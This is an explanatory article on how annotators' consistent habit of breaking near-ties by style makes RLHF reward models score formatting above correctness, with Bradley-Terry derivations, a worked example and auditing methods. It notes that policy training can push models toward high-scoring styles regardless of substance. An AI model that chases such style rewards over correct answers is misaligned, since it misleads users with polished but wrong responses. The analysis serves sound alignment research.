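# How consistently broken near-ties teach reward models to prefer style

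## Reward models, paired choices and near-ties

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward, which estimates how much people would like the response. Developers of language models build reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can choose between two answers. The training data therefore consist of pairs of responses with the preferred one marked. Developers then use the reward model to train a chatbot to produce responses that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

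In many of these pairs, the two answers are about equally good. An annotator who must pick a winner may pick the longer one, or the one with bullet points. If most annotators lean the same way, training teaches the reward model to score that style higher, just as it would for a real difference in quality.

### From two answers to a trained policy

The pipeline starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. Suppose the prompt is "How long do I boil an egg if I want a runny yolk?" Language models generate text partly at random, so sampling twice gives two different responses. Response A is "Six minutes in boiling water, then cold water to stop the cooking." Response B gives the same advice, but as a numbered list with the time in bold and a cheerful opening line. An annotator looks at both and picks B, and that choice becomes one row of training data.

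The reward model itself is usually a copy of the instruction-following model with a small extra layer that turns its last internal state into one number, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains. Training fits these numbers to the annotators' choices through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams from match results:

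P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the two rewards, and the logistic function σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training lowers the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_winner − r_loser)

Suppose the half-trained model gives A a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.8. The formula puts B's chance of winning at 40%. The annotator chose B, so the loss is 0.91, and the next training step raises B's reward relative to A's. If the annotator had chosen A, the loss would have been 0.51, and the step would have raised A's reward relative to B's.

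The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Adding 100 to both changes nothing, so a reward of 1.2 means nothing by itself. The difference, called the reward gap, is the logarithm of the odds that annotators prefer one response to the other. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 (a 73% chance), and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance.

These readings can be accurate in practice. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic compared their models' reward gaps with people's choices. Models trained on helpfulness data alone were very well calibrated, and those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. A well-calibrated model can still prefer style, because a reward gap is a forecast of what annotators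 will pick, and an accurate forecast will favour numbered lists if annotators do.

In the last stage the language model becomes the "policy", the thing that training now adjusts. It generates responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this process would drift towards whatever odd text happens to score highest. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which they call the reference policy. In the form that Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give for the standard objective, training maximizes the average of

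reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The KL coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence, so a smaller β lets the reward change the policy more.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) reaches the same kind of policy without a separate reward model. It defines a response's reward as β times the log of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. It then puts the difference between the two responses' rewards into the same logistic loss. DPO therefore trains the policy directly on the annotators' choices, so any habit in those choices also affects the policy directly.

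### Substance and style

Substance is what makes a response good for the task, meaning its correctness, relevance and completeness. Style is the surface properties that can change without affecting substance, such as length, lists, bold type, emojis, jargon and tone. The two egg answers have the same substance in different styles. A third response, C, might read: "Twelve minutes in boiling water, then cold water to stop the cooking." Its style matches A's, but its substance differs because following it produces a solid yolk.

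A and C form a clear pair, meaning that one response is noticeably better in substance. A and B form a near-tie, where any difference in substance is too small for annotators to judge reliably. Whether a pair is clear or a near-tie therefore depends on who is judging. If one of two explanations of a tax rule contains a subtle mistake, they are a clear pair to an accountant but a near-tie to someone with no tax training and three minutes to decide.

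Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) use an idealized version of the same distinction in *Selective Tie Learning*. They split a response's properties into "core" features, which alone determine the preference, and "spurious" features, which may correlate with the preference in the training data. They define a tie as a pair of responses with identical core features and different spurious ones. Real near-ties only approximate this, since rewriting an answer as a list nearly always adds or drops a little content.

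The annotator who picked B arguably made no mistake in the near-tie itself. A numbered list is easy to follow at the stove, and Lambert argues that style matters to how well information reaches a reader. The harm comes when a reward model that has learned to favour numbered lists also adds reward to one that recommends twelve minutes, where the format should not decide the comparison.

### Forced choice

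Many preference datasets record only which response in each pair won. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes as the first open general-domain dataset of human preferences, contains over 160,000 such pairs. Even when annotators can express more than which response they prefer, the scale often has no option for a tie. Lambert gives the example of an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which has no midpoint because the number of points is even. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's annotators rated the preferred response as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better, none of which means "equal".

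Researchers also tend to discard strength ratings before training. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons in which the crowdworker had expressed the weakest available preference, and treated the rest as binary and equally weighted. This filter removes the pairs that annotators found closest, but keeps every pair where an annotator felt slightly more sure, whether or not they had good reason to.

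The loss function doesn't account for the annotator's confidence either. If the reward model currently gives both responses in a pair the same reward, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, whichever response wins. The gradient on the reward gap is also equally strong whether the annotator saw at once that twelve minutes was wrong or picked a response arbitrarily, because the training data records both judgments in the same way.

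Much of the comparison data may consist of near-ties that people decide by guessing. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, where random guessing would give 50%. Agreement would be about 63% if both groups recognized the better response in a quarter of the pairs and guessed on the rest. Firm disagreements about what counts as helpful could also explain the low agreement.

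*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) trained ten reward models on the HH-RLHF data, each with the examples in a different random order. It measured the strength of each preference as the average gap between the models' scores for the chosen and rejected responses, then sorted the pairs by strength into 20 groups. The stronger the preference, the more often the human label agreed with the choice made by OpenAI's GPT-4. Low agreement suggests unreliable labels, but it doesn't show how many pairs are near-ties, because the weakest groups also include pairs where the annotator seems to have picked the worse response, and GPT-4 has preferences of its own.

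### Why a capable model produces near-ties

Both responses in a pair often come from the same model or from close relatives. Lambert explains that preference data work best when they come from the family of models being trained, because each model has its own patterns and the reward model has to be reliable on the text it will later score. He also notes that there is little public evidence for this practice. But two samples from one model draw on the same knowledge. If the model knows how long to boil an egg, both samples will give about six minutes and differ mostly in wording and layout.

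As an already accurate model improves, it produces more near-ties and fewer pairs with one right and one wrong answer, which are the easiest to judge. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability *a*, independently each time. The chance that one of two samples is right and the other wrong is 2*a*(1 − *a*), which is 42% at 70% accuracy and less than 10% at 95% accuracy. If the model always gets some questions right and always fails on others, the share is lower still for the same overall accuracy. The remaining pairs can be near-ties whether both answers are right or both are wrong, though some will differ in completeness or relevance.

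*Llama 2* (2023) describes this effect in 14 weekly batches of Meta's annotations, over a million comparisons in all, collected while the model that supplied the responses kept improving. The share of pairs that annotators rated "negligibly better or unsure" rose sharply from batch to batch, and the share with a strong preference fell. The report attributes this to the difficulty of choosing between two equally high-quality responses. The annotator pool also grew and the conversations became longer over the same weeks, which may have contributed.

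Data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare the answers of two anonymous models, also show that people often call a tie when they can, and more often when the models are closely matched. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes. Among pairs that users rated almost equal overall, the median is 21.1%. These comparisons are between different models, so they are weak evidence of how often two samples from a single model would tie.

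Reward models lose accuracy in the same region. Bai and colleagues kept only the pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and found that accuracy dropped as they raised the threshold. They attribute the drop partly to the similar quality of the paired responses, and also to the scarcity of very good examples in the training data and the greater skill needed to compare sophisticated answers.

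### Random error and shared habit

Near-ties would do little harm if annotators broke them at random. More data reduces random error, but it doesn't reduce a consistent preference for one style. Suppose annotators judge 10,000 near-ties, each between a numbered list and plain prose. If they choose at random, lists win about 5,000 times, give or take 50, and with a million near-ties the lists' share of wins is almost always within a tenth of a percentage point of one half. But if annotators who cannot see a difference in substance choose the list six times out of ten, lists win about 6,000 of the 10,000 pairs and about 600,000 of the million.

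The averaging happens across different prompts, because the training data rarely includes two judgments of the same pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that each response typically appears in just one comparison, and that training must rely on features that responses share. The simplest such reward model is a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Mistaken clicks on the egg question and on a question about mortgages push the weight on "has a numbered list" in unrelated directions, whereas a habit of choosing lists pushes it the same way both times.

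Sun and colleagues also explain that the Bradley-Terry model assumes each annotator judges a response by its true value plus a personal bias. The difference between the biases for two responses is assumed to be an independent random draw from a logistic distribution centred on zero. A shared liking for lists violates this assumption, because the draws centre on some positive number *h* whenever the first response has a list and the second has none. The probability that annotators choose the list is then σ(r_list − r_plain + *h*). The fitted reward gap includes both the difference in true value and *h*, because the two cannot be separated using the choices alone.

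Random labeling errors also affect the reward model, but they weaken its preference for substance without teaching it to favor any particular style. If annotators would choose the better response in a clear pair 90% of the time, and one label in ten then flips by accident, the observed share falls to 82% and the fitted reward gap shrinks from 2.2 to 1.5.

A habit can survive averaging if it is common among the people who do the labelling, even if it isn't universal. Those people can be few. When Bai and colleagues reviewed their workforce, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data gathered by then. One person's fondness for lists can strongly affect a dataset like that. The same crowdworkers often preferred responses containing broken web links. A link looks like evidence, and the researchers had not expected their annotators to do much fact-checking. Lambert lists verbosity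 and formatting among the biases that data collection commonly introduces.

Buying more labels of the same kind will not solve the problem. In a simplified setting where the policy depends on fixed features of each response, Moya and colleagues trace the reliance on spurious features to the distribution of the training pairs. One of the two causes they identify is an average difference in style between winners and losers, which annotators create when they share a habit for breaking near-ties. The resulting reliance remains even with unlimited data, and its size depends on how lopsided the annotators' choices are.

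## Why consistent tie-breaking gives style a large reward

Even if annotators ignore style whenever one answer is clearly better, their choices can still train a reward model to give style a large reward. A small invented dataset shows how this happens.

### A worked example

Each response in the dataset has two properties, substance and style. Substance is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Style is 0 for plain prose, 1 for a numbered list, and 2 for a numbered list with bold headings. The two responses in every pair differ by exactly 1 in style.

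In 70% of the pairs, both answers are right or both are wrong. Annotators choose the more styled answer in 75% of these near-ties, so the tie-breaking rate, q, is 0.75. If they favored neither style, q would be 0.5. In the other 30%, the clear pairs, only one answer is right, and annotators choose it 80% of the time regardless of style. The right answer is the more styled one in half of the clear pairs, so style does not predict which answer is right.

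The reward model has one weight for each property:

reward = u × substance + v × style

The style weight, v, is the change in reward when a response gains one step of style and its substance stays the same. The substance weight, u, is the reward for being right. Training a reward model is logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, and the loss reaches its minimum where its slope with respect to each weight is zero. For a given kind of pair, the slope is the predicted win rate minus the observed one, multiplied by the difference in the property. Setting the total slope for substance to zero gives:

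0.15 × [0.80 − σ(u + v)] + 0.15 × [0.80 − σ(u − v)] = 0

The first bracket covers clear pairs in which the right answer has more style, and the second covers those in which it has less. Near-ties drop out because their substance doesn't differ. They dominate the condition for style:

0.70 × [0.75 − σ(v)] + 0.15 × [0.80 − σ(u + v)] − 0.15 × [0.80 − σ(u − v)] = 0

The last term has a minus sign because the right answer in those pairs is one step lower in style. Solving the two equations numerically gives a substance weight of about 1.60 and a style weight of about 0.84.

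Two steps of style are therefore worth 1.68, slightly more than being right. A list with bold headings that recommends boiling the egg for twelve minutes would score above a plain sentence that recommends six. Annotators never compared responses two steps apart in style, and when the wrong answer was one step ahead, they chose the right answer as often as when the right answer was one step ahead. The linear model extrapolates from one step to two. A neural network's reward for style might level off instead, but training on these pairs would not make it do so.

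Now suppose the clear pairs are harder to judge, so that annotators choose the right answer only 60% of the time. Replacing 0.80 with 0.60 in both equations gives weights of about 0.46 for substance and 0.74 for style, so one step of style now adds more reward than being right. The table compares the annotators' choices with the fitted model's predictions in both cases.

| Kind of pair and predicted winner | Share of pairs | Annotators, easier case | Model, easier case | Annotators, harder case | Model, harder case |
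|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie: more styled response | 70% | 75% | 70% | 75% | 68% |
| Clear pair, right answer more styled: right answer | 15% | 80% | 92% | 60% | 77% |
| Clear pair, right answer plainer: right answer | 15% | 80% | 68% | 60% | 43% |

The model has only one style weight for both near-ties and clear pairs, so it makes style matter too little in near-ties and too much in clear pairs. Near-ties alone would give a style weight of log 3, or about 1.10. Including the clear pairs lowers it to 0.84 in the easier case, because style varies in those pairs without affecting the choice.

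In the harder case, the model ranks the two responses wrongly in every clear pair where the right answer is less styled. This barely lowers its overall accuracy. It agrees with the annotators on 67.5% of pairs, compared with 70.5% for a model that always picks the right answer in clear pairs and the styled one in near-ties. When annotators choose the right answer less than about 66% of the time, with everything else unchanged, the model rewards one step of style more than being right.

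### Consistency and importance

A right answer is worth the same in both cases, since a person who follows the twelve-minute recipe gets a solid yolk either way. The reward for avoiding the mistake fell from 1.60 to 0.46 only because annotators became less reliable at spotting it.

Style gets a large reward because the reward gap depends on how consistently annotators choose one response over another, and their choices don't show how much they care. If every annotator always picked the numbered list, the best-fitting style weight would be infinite, even if their preference was very slight. If 55% of annotators noticed a subtle, potentially fatal error in a medical answer, those comparisons alone would justify a reward gap of only 0.2.

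Consistency would be a good guide to importance if every comparison were equally hard to judge. The Bradley-Terry model assumes this, since the random draws Sun and colleagues describe follow the same distribution for every pair. Under that assumption, a larger difference in value overcomes the randomness more often, so the size of the difference can be inferred from the win rate. But anyone can see whether a response has a list, while checking its content takes knowledge and time. Suppose being right is worth ten times as much as having a list. If judgments of correctness are 27 times noisier than judgments of layout, annotators could choose the right answer 60% of the time and the list 75% of the time.

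The same problem appears when people disagree because they want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a company that trains a chatbot to advise high school students about college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The information is a small nuisance to them but very valuable to the low-income minority. Including it has the higher average value, but answers that include it lose most comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

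Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry fit in such cases ranks responses by their Borda count, a response's average chance of beating the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can assign any score to any response, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs.

Their theorem also helps explain the style effect. Take four answers to one question: a right list, a right plain answer, a wrong list and a wrong plain answer. Suppose annotators compare all six possible pairs equally often, so a third of the comparisons are near-ties. As in the harder case, the list wins 75% of the near-ties and the right answer wins 60% of the clear pairs. The right plain answer then wins 25%, 60% and 60% of its comparisons, an average of 48%. The wrong list wins 75%, 40% and 40%, an average of 52%. The fitted model will therefore score the wrong list higher, although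 60% of annotators prefer the right plain answer in a direct comparison. Style can outweigh correctness even when near-ties are a minority of the data and the reward model is completely flexible.

Collecting more comparisons of the same type cannot always recover what people value on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that every method that learns only from choices will rank responses wrongly for some combination of values and hidden differences between annotators. They also show that the fitted rewards put responses in the right order if the random part of people's judgments has the same distribution for every response and that distribution isn't too unusual in shape. A shared liking for lists breaks that condition too.

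Their experiment on the HH-RLHF data shows a language-model-based reward model trading off two criteria at a rate nobody specified. Raters chose the more helpful response in one half of the data and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers then tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness half scored the harmful response above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness half and 25.1% for a model trained on both. The two criteria were deliberate, so the experiment doesn't show how annotators break near-ties, but it does show that the loss blends separate judgments into a single score.

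### Why no scalar reward fits both kinds of pair

A larger network might seem able to learn the annotators' actual rule, which is to judge by substance where it differs and by style otherwise. For a model that gives each response a single number, this is impossible. Take the same four answers, with the win rates from the easier case. An exact fit would need these reward gaps:

r(right list) − r(right plain) = log 3, because the list wins 75% to 25%

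r(right plain) − r(wrong list) = log 4, because the right answer wins 80% to 20%

r(wrong list) − r(wrong plain) = log 3, because the list wins 75% to 25%

Adding the three lines gives a gap of log 36 between the right list and the wrong plain answer, so the model would predict that the right list wins 97% of the time. Annotators choose it only 80% of the time, which requires a gap of log 4. The two gaps match only if q is 0.5.

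Annotators prefer the right list to the right plain answer, the right plain answer to the wrong list, and the wrong list to the wrong plain answer. These preferences are not circular, so a single score can reproduce their order, but the log-odds don't add up as the Bradley-Terry model requires. Circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are a more severe problem because no set of scores can rank the responses consistently. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that no scalar reward can capture them perfectly.

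If near-ties are split evenly between pairs of right answers and pairs of wrong ones, a model that can give each of the four answers any score still ends up with the same weights as the linear model, 1.60 and 0.84. This is because the data are then symmetric between right and wrong answers.

An exact fit is impossible only when the data contain both kinds of near-tie. If annotators saw only near-ties between two right answers, a flexible model could fit every comparison exactly by adding 1.10 to the reward of a right list and subtracting 1.10 from that of a wrong one. The linear model could not, because it has a single style weight. A large network could also memorize the winner of each training pair if each response appears only once, but this would not help it score new responses.

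A wrong model of how people choose can distort the size of the gaps between rewards even when it gets their order right. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) analyses the resulting bias in measured preference strength. To reduce this bias, the paper uses a Bradley-Terry model extended to include ties, but it had no real dataset of human comparisons with ties to test this on.

### Which feature is easier to learn

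In the easier case, knowing which answer is right in a clear pair reveals more about the label than knowing which response has more style in a near-tie. Before looking at a pair, an observer guessing the winner faces one bit of uncertainty, as with a fair coin. Knowing which response has more style reduces the uncertainty in a near-tie to 0.81 bits, a gain of 0.19 bits of information. Knowing which answer is right in a clear pair gains 0.28 bits. This is a reason to doubt that a reward model learns style because style is the most learnable property in the data.

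Each clear pair is therefore more informative, but there are fewer of them. Multiplying by the shares of 70% and 30% gives the information per pair in the whole dataset:

| Source of information | Bits per pair |
|---|---|
| Style, in near-ties | 0.13 |
| Substance, if annotators choose the right answer 80% of the time | 0.08 |
| Substance, if annotators choose the right answer 60% of the time | 0.009 |

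Lowering the annotators' success rate from 80% to 60% removes about nine tenths of the information about substance, because that information is roughly proportional to the square of the success rate's distance from 50%.

The figure for style applies only if the observer can tell near-ties from clear pairs. A reward model that used only style, and couldn't tell which pairs were near-ties, would gain 0.09 bits per pair. It would still be more accurate than a model that used only substance, at 67.5% against 59% in the easier case.

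In the easier case, style carries more information per pair, but substance has the larger weight. The two measures can differ because information depends heavily on how many pairs a property helps to decide, while weight depends mainly on how reliably the property predicts the winner in pairs where it varies. Information is a better guide to what a model gains by learning a property at all, and so to which property it might learn if it could learn only one.

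A binary label also leaves out the reason for the choice, so a model can predict the label correctly for the wrong reasons. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied generative reward models, which write a critique of two responses before choosing one, and compared these critiques with human critiques of the same pairs. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the response that people had preferred, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a smaller model trained as a reward model. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the critiques matched the human ones, including its own critiques. Correct answers to mathematical problems rarely came with invalid reasoning. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of possible answers, since a guess between two responses is right half the time. Their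 models are not Bradley-Terry models, but binary labels have the same weakness for both kinds.

A separate claim is that neural networks have a simplicity bias, meaning that they learn simple features first even when complex ones would predict the labels just as well. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) reviews research on supervised learning in which gradient descent fits easier features early in training. Harder features can then receive too little of the remaining gradient, which is called gradient starvation.

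If the same holds for reward models, it would favour style further, because a model can detect a numbered list from a few characters but needs to know about eggs to detect a wrong boiling time. This is an inference, since the theories that Moya and colleagues review concern labels on single examples, and they caution that these don't extend directly to training on pairs. A reward model also starts from a language model that may already represent whether an answer is correct, in which case substance could be almost as easy to use as style. The worked example doesn't rely on simplicity bias, since its linear model can use both properties equally easily.

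### The general result

Moya and colleagues derive a formula for the weights with any number of features. They study DPO with a log-linear policy, in which a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, apart from a normalizing constant. The DPO loss then becomes logistic regression on the feature differences between winning and losing responses. With β set to 1 and the reference weights set to zero, the same math applies to an ordinary reward model with fixed features.

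The logistic function makes the equations impossible to solve in general, so they replace it with a straight line, σ(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4, which is accurate when reward gaps are small. Setting the average gradient to zero then gives:

weights = (2/β) × Σ⁻¹μ

Here μ lists the average difference between the winner and the loser in each feature. The matrix Σ contains the average squared difference in each feature and the average product of the differences in each pair of features. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ corrects for how much the features vary and overlap.

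In the easier case of the worked example, the average difference is 0.30 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.18 in substance and 0.70 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.35 in style. Clear pairs add nothing to the style average because the right answer is the plainer one in half of them. The average squared difference is 0.30 for substance and 1 for style, and the average product of the two differences is zero. The formula therefore gives a substance weight of 2 × 0.18 / 0.30 = 1.2 and a style weight of 2 × 0.35 / 1 = 0.70.

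The exact weights were 1.60 for substance and 0.84 for style. The formula gets the order right but underestimates both, because the logistic curve flattens as reward gaps grow. According to Moya and colleagues, the error in the straight-line approximation stays below 0.02 for gaps up to 1 and below 0.12 for gaps up to 2, but the largest gap in the example is 2.44. They propose a correction that scales all the weights up according to how flat the curve is at the fitted solution. Here it gives 1.57 and 0.92, which is nearly right for substance and too high for style. In the harder case, where the gaps are smaller, the uncorrected formula gives 0.40 and 0.70, close to the exact 0.46 and 0.74.

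Style's weight also grows faster early in training. When all the weights are near zero, each grows in proportion to its average difference, so style's grows almost twice as fast as substance's (0.35 to 0.18). Under the straight-line approximation with plain gradient descent, style's weight stays larger until it reaches about 92% of its final value, when substance's has reached 54%. Stopping early would therefore leave a model that favours style more than the fully trained one does. Optimizers that adjust the step size for each weight could shrink or remove this effect.

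#### Mean spurious bias and correlation leakage

With one substance feature and one style feature, and β set to 1, the formula for the style weight becomes:

v = 2 × (C × m_style − X × m_substance) / (C × S − X²)

The two *m* terms are the average differences between winners and losers. C and S are the average squared differences in substance and style. X is the average product of the two differences, which is positive when better answers tend to be more styled.

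Style can gain weight first through mean spurious bias, where winners have more style than losers on average. If X is zero, the formula reduces to 2 × m_style / S, so any such difference produces a style weight. Under this formula, tie training, which adds equally good pairs with randomly assigned winners, should help because it increases S without favouring either style.

Correlation leakage is the other way style gains reward. The reward model gives style reward that belongs to substance because the two occur together in the training pairs. Suppose annotators now break near-ties by tossing a coin, but the correct response is the more styled one in 80% of clear pairs. The more styled response would then win 55.4% of all pairs, and a reward model that couldn't detect correctness would give style a weight of 0.22, even though no annotator had paid attention to style.

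If the model can detect correctness, it no longer rewards style in the same dataset. A substance weight of log 4 and a style weight of zero fit every kind of pair exactly, and the two terms in the formula's numerator cancel. Moya and colleagues prove that either a mean difference in style or a correlation with substance leads to a nonzero style weight in all but exceptional cases. The coin-toss dataset is one of those exceptions, and not an obscure one. *Mind the Gap* proves that if people's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model and the reward model can represent the true reward, the true reward is also the best fit. Correlation alone is therefore harmless when annotators choose by substance as Bradley-Terry describes and the model can measure substance well. In practice, neither condition is likely to hold fully.

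One of the simulations by Moya and colleagues comes close to this exception. Its annotators judged by substance alone, but substance and style were correlated. The style weights rose early in training and then drifted down, but after 15,000 steps they were still above the values the formula predicts. Moya and colleagues attribute this to reward gaps that had grown too large for the approximation, though the result would look similar if training had not yet converged.

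A tie-breaking habit and a correlation between style and substance distort the weights more together than either does alone. If q returns to 0.75 in the coin-toss dataset, the exact solution gives substance a weight of 1.00 and style a weight of 0.87. The annotators choose as they did in the original example in every kind of pair, and only the mix of clear pairs has changed. The distortion mainly affects substance, which loses over a third of its weight because style now predicts many of the same winners. The straight-line formula exaggerates the effect and wrongly puts style ahead, giving substance 0.73 and style 0.78.

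#### Why more data doesn't help

Adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't change the averages in μ and Σ, so it only makes the estimate of the unwanted weight more precise. In the worked example, 10,000 pairs would give a style weight of 0.84 with a standard error of about 0.025, and a million pairs would reduce the standard error to about 0.0025.

Moya and colleagues turn this into a bound on how far a trained model falls short of the best possible one on new kinds of pairs. One part of the shortfall comes from limited data and shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs. The other part comes from the difference between the training pairs and the new ones, and does not depend on the size of the dataset.

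They tested this in a simulation with 200 to 50,000 training pairs. Style was correlated with substance during training, and the correlation reversed at test time. As the dataset grew, accuracy on pairs like the training data rose slightly, while accuracy on the reversed pairs levelled off just below chance. The simulation also limited the overall size of the weights, which can itself spread weight across correlated features, so the result may not come from the data alone.

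A style weight causes no error of this kind as long as style predicts the winners as it did in training. If that relationship disappears, the weight adds noise to every score, and if it reverses, the weight raises the worse response's score relative to the better one's. Moya and colleagues give the example of a model trained on correct, verbose code from experts and later used to score incorrect, verbose code from beginners. Policy training can itself cause such a change, because it makes high-scoring styles more common regardless of substance.

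The formula assumes fixed features and small reward gaps, and the bound also assumes that the new pairs vary in a similar way to the training pairs. The formula doesn't assume that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, so it can describe a tie-breaking habit that no scalar reward fits. Neural networks learn their own features and often produce large reward gaps, so the formula cannot predict their style weights exactly. In experiments with small neural networks and a language model, Moya and colleagues found the same reliance on spurious features, but they had built the correlations into the data. They leave tests on natural preference data to future work.

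## Measuring near-ties and how annotators break them

The worked example used invented figures, in which near-ties made up 70% of the pairs and annotators chose the more styled response in 75% of those near-ties. To estimate both figures for a real dataset, an auditor sorts the pairs into near-ties and clear pairs and counts how often the more styled response wins in each group. The auditor then fits a regression to separate the effects of style features that tend to occur together.

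### Finding the near-ties

The most direct sign of a near-tie is an annotator voting for a tie. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes MultiPref, a dataset that allows tie votes and has four annotators judge each of about 10,000 pairs. An annotator who votes for a tie doesn't pick a winner, so that vote can't show how annotators break ties. But when several annotators judge the same pair, one person's tie vote can identify a near-tie and the others' choices can show how they broke it. Tie votes also miss annotators who like lists so much that they never see a tie. Some platforms don't keep tie votes. Since May 2026, Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) has counted votes from ordinary chats that it turns into comparisons. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it leaves out the comparisons that users skip, so users picked a winner in all the ones it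 counts.

If annotators cannot call a tie, their weakest rating can serve as a substitute. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* had to choose a winner unless neither response was valid, and the mildest option was "slightly better". The researchers wanted to discourage neutral ratings and make annotators look for small differences. Their data favour the second response, a pattern unrelated to style. After averaging, it won about 56% of the slight preferences but only 52% of the stronger ones. The paper notes that the second response may have come from better models more often. But a real difference in quality would normally show up more in the strong preferences, so a habit of favouring the second response seems at least as likely.

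The rating "slightly better" covers small real differences as well as near-ties. It misses near-ties in which an annotator liked the formatting enough to choose "better" or "much better".

Disagreement between annotators is a weaker sign of a near-tie than it appears. Suppose three people independently judge every pair in the worked example, at the same rates as before. They would split two to one on 56% of the near-ties, but also on 48% of the clear pairs, because each person misjudges a clear pair one time in five. Near-ties would therefore make up 73% of the split pairs, barely more than their 70% share of the dataset. The remaining near-ties would look clear because all three annotators agreed, and in 96% of those they would have chosen the more styled response.

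Counting all the votes in split pairs also biases the result, because when two annotators disagree about a pair, the styled response always gets exactly half the votes. An auditor can avoid this by selecting pairs on which two annotators disagree and scoring each pair using only a third annotator's choice.

Scoring each response separately is another way to find near-ties. Before comparing the two responses, the HelpSteer2 annotators rated each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. When the helpfulness scores were equal, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. *HelpSteer2-Preference* interprets this as evidence that comparisons pick up finer differences than scores do, but a shared liking for some style would produce the same result.

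Equal scores can hide real differences because a five-point scale is coarse. Annotators may also credit tidy formatting when they rate helpfulness, so a weaker but well-formatted answer can tie with a better plain one. Matching pairs on correctness instead of helpfulness reduces this problem. Reward gaps from a trained model are a poor substitute for these ratings, because the model may already have learned to reward style.

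Filtering can strengthen the preference for style in the remaining data. *HelpSteer2-Preference* averages the three most similar ratings for each pair and drops the 22% of pairs whose average rounds to zero. When three annotators each have a slight preference, this rule drops the pair if they split two to one and keeps it if they agree. If each annotator favors the styled response in 75% of near-ties, the rule would remove 56% of those pairs but raise the styled response's win rate in the rest to 96%.

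Filtering also raises agreement between annotators, which makes the data look more reliable. The paper measures agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It rose from 0.489 in the raw preferences to 0.878 after all the filtering. An auditor should therefore compute the tie-breaking rate twice, before filtering to learn about the annotators and after filtering to learn what the reward model will train on.

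Under the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines, annotators were supposed to judge first by how well a response follows instructions, then by correctness, and then by formatting. Annotators who follow these rules will decide by formatting exactly when the first two criteria don't settle the choice, so they will consistently break ties by style.

### Counting wins in each group

Once the pairs are sorted, the tie-breaking rate is a simple count. For 1,000 pairs from the easier case of the worked example, the counts would be:

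| Kind of pair | Pairs | Wins for the more styled response | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ties | 700 | 525 | 75% |
| Clear pairs, right answer more styled | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| Clear pairs, right answer plainer | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| All clear pairs | 300 | 150 | 50% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 675 | 67.5% |

The annotators strongly favor style in near-ties and not at all in clear pairs, but the pooled rate of 67.5% makes this look like a moderate preference for style in all pairs. If the right answer were usually the more styled one, the same 675 wins could be split into 455 in near-ties (65% of them) and 220 in clear pairs (73%). The annotators' habit would then be weaker, and part of the pooled rate would come from a real association between style and substance.

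Because of that association, the table divides the clear pairs by which answer has more style. If the right answer is the more styled one in 80% of clear pairs, the styled response wins 68% of them even when annotators ignore style. Averaging its win rates for the two kinds of clear pair, with equal weight, gives 50% and removes the effect. The auditor needs an answer key or an expert to identify the right answer, because using the annotators' own choices would make the "right" answer win every time.

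Sorting errors shrink the measured difference between near-ties and clear pairs. If a fifth of each group is sorted into the other, the measured rates become 73% and 59% instead of 75% and 50%. The true difference is therefore probably larger than the measured one, provided the errors are unrelated to style. They would be related to style if annotators overrated lists.

The number of near-ties needed depends on how small a habit the auditor wants to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of finding a true rate of q, it is approximately:

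n = [(0.98 + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))) / (q − 0.5)]²

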